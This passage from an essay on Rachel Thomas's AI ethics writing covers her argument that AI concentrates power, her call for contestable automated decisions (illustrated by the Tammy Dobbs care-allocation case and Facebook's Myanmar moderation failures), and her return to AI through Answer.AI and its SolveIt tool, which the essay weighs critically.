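Thomas (2023) raised a further doubt, which better appraisals would not remove, in *The real risk of AI is how it concentrates power*, an essay adapted from a talk she gave in late 2021. She cited the organisers of a 2020 workshop, who had pointed out that a system's designers have far more power over it than the people it affects. The organisers warned that ethics work can widen this gap if it concentrates on centralised solutions. Even an effective in-house team could widen the gap, because the company still decides what counts as a problem and whether to fix it.

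She proposed contestability as a remedy, which means designing a system from the start so that people can question its results. She gave the example of Tammy Dobbs, an American who lost some of the care she needed to get out of bed and eat breakfast because of a bug in the software that allocated it. When Dobbs asked for an explanation, she heard only that the algorithm had decided. A long court case revealed the error. The algorithm's creator, who earned royalties from it, said that explaining was not the company's responsibility and blamed policymakers.

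Another of her examples suggests that warning executives is not enough. From 2013 onwards, people told Facebook's executives that users in Myanmar were inciting violence against an ethnic minority. At the start of 2015 the company had two contractors who spoke Burmese, and it hired two more that year. In Germany, where it faced a fine, it quickly hired over a thousand moderators. This complicates the Brookings argument, because access to executives helps only if they have a reason to listen. It also supports the view, common among Ali's interviewees, that companies would take ethics more seriously if the law imposed financial penalties, though some interviewees worried that uniform rules could make matters worse.

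The essay is about people subject to automated decisions, and Thomas wanted their appeals to be "meaningful and timely". She did not extend this standard to researchers whose employers control what they publish, but it would fit them well, and Google offered Gebru no such appeal.

In this essay, Thomas quoted Gebru on who creates a system and who owns its data, but she did not mention how Gebru had left Google. She does not appear to have commented on the departure again after December 2020. Her writing about Google since then concerns its products and power.

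### Leaving AI and coming back

By the time the essay on power appeared, Thomas had left AI to study for a master's degree in microbiology and immunology. In *My friends all hate AI; I just joined an AI startup*, Thomas (2026) says she left because of burnout after years of pushing back against companies with far more money and reach. The startup is Answer.AI, which grew out of fast.ai while she was away and where her co-founder Jeremy Howard works. Thomas published that post in August, and her *Archive*, the list of posts on her site, has an entry for 20 October 2026 headed "Update: I've returned to fast.ai".

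Her criticisms have hardly softened. She wrote that AI ethics "is still often treated as a marketing exercise", or else dwells on theoretical questions and neglects people who are suffering. At the University of San Francisco, she had helped make an ethics course compulsory for master's students in data science because she wanted ethics to be part of their training, not something to discuss after the technical work. She and Howard had also founded fast.ai partly to weaken a small elite's control of AI. Ten years later, she wrote that the handful of billionaires who run the leading laboratories have more power than ever.

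Thomas justified going back by saying that these companies do not own AI, and that people who dislike what they are doing with it can build something else. Her example was Answer.AI's SolveIt, a tool that lets people edit the AI's responses and decide what to do next. It follows the mathematician George Pólya's four stages of solving a problem: understand it, devise a plan, carry it out and look back at the result. She argued that a chatbot that rushes to a finished answer leaves people without the understanding to judge whether the answer is right.

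This is consistent with what she had written before, but it does not show whether ethics work inside a large company can succeed, because she has not taken such a job. She was also recommending her new employer's product, and gave no evidence that its users understand more or catch more errors than users of ordinary chatbots. Answer.AI is a company too, and small companies can put revenue first as easily as large ones. Thomas herself saw a different danger, that the big laboratories could stop small companies from building on their models. She gave the example of Anthropic, which had announced plans to charge more for its software development kit than for its web app.
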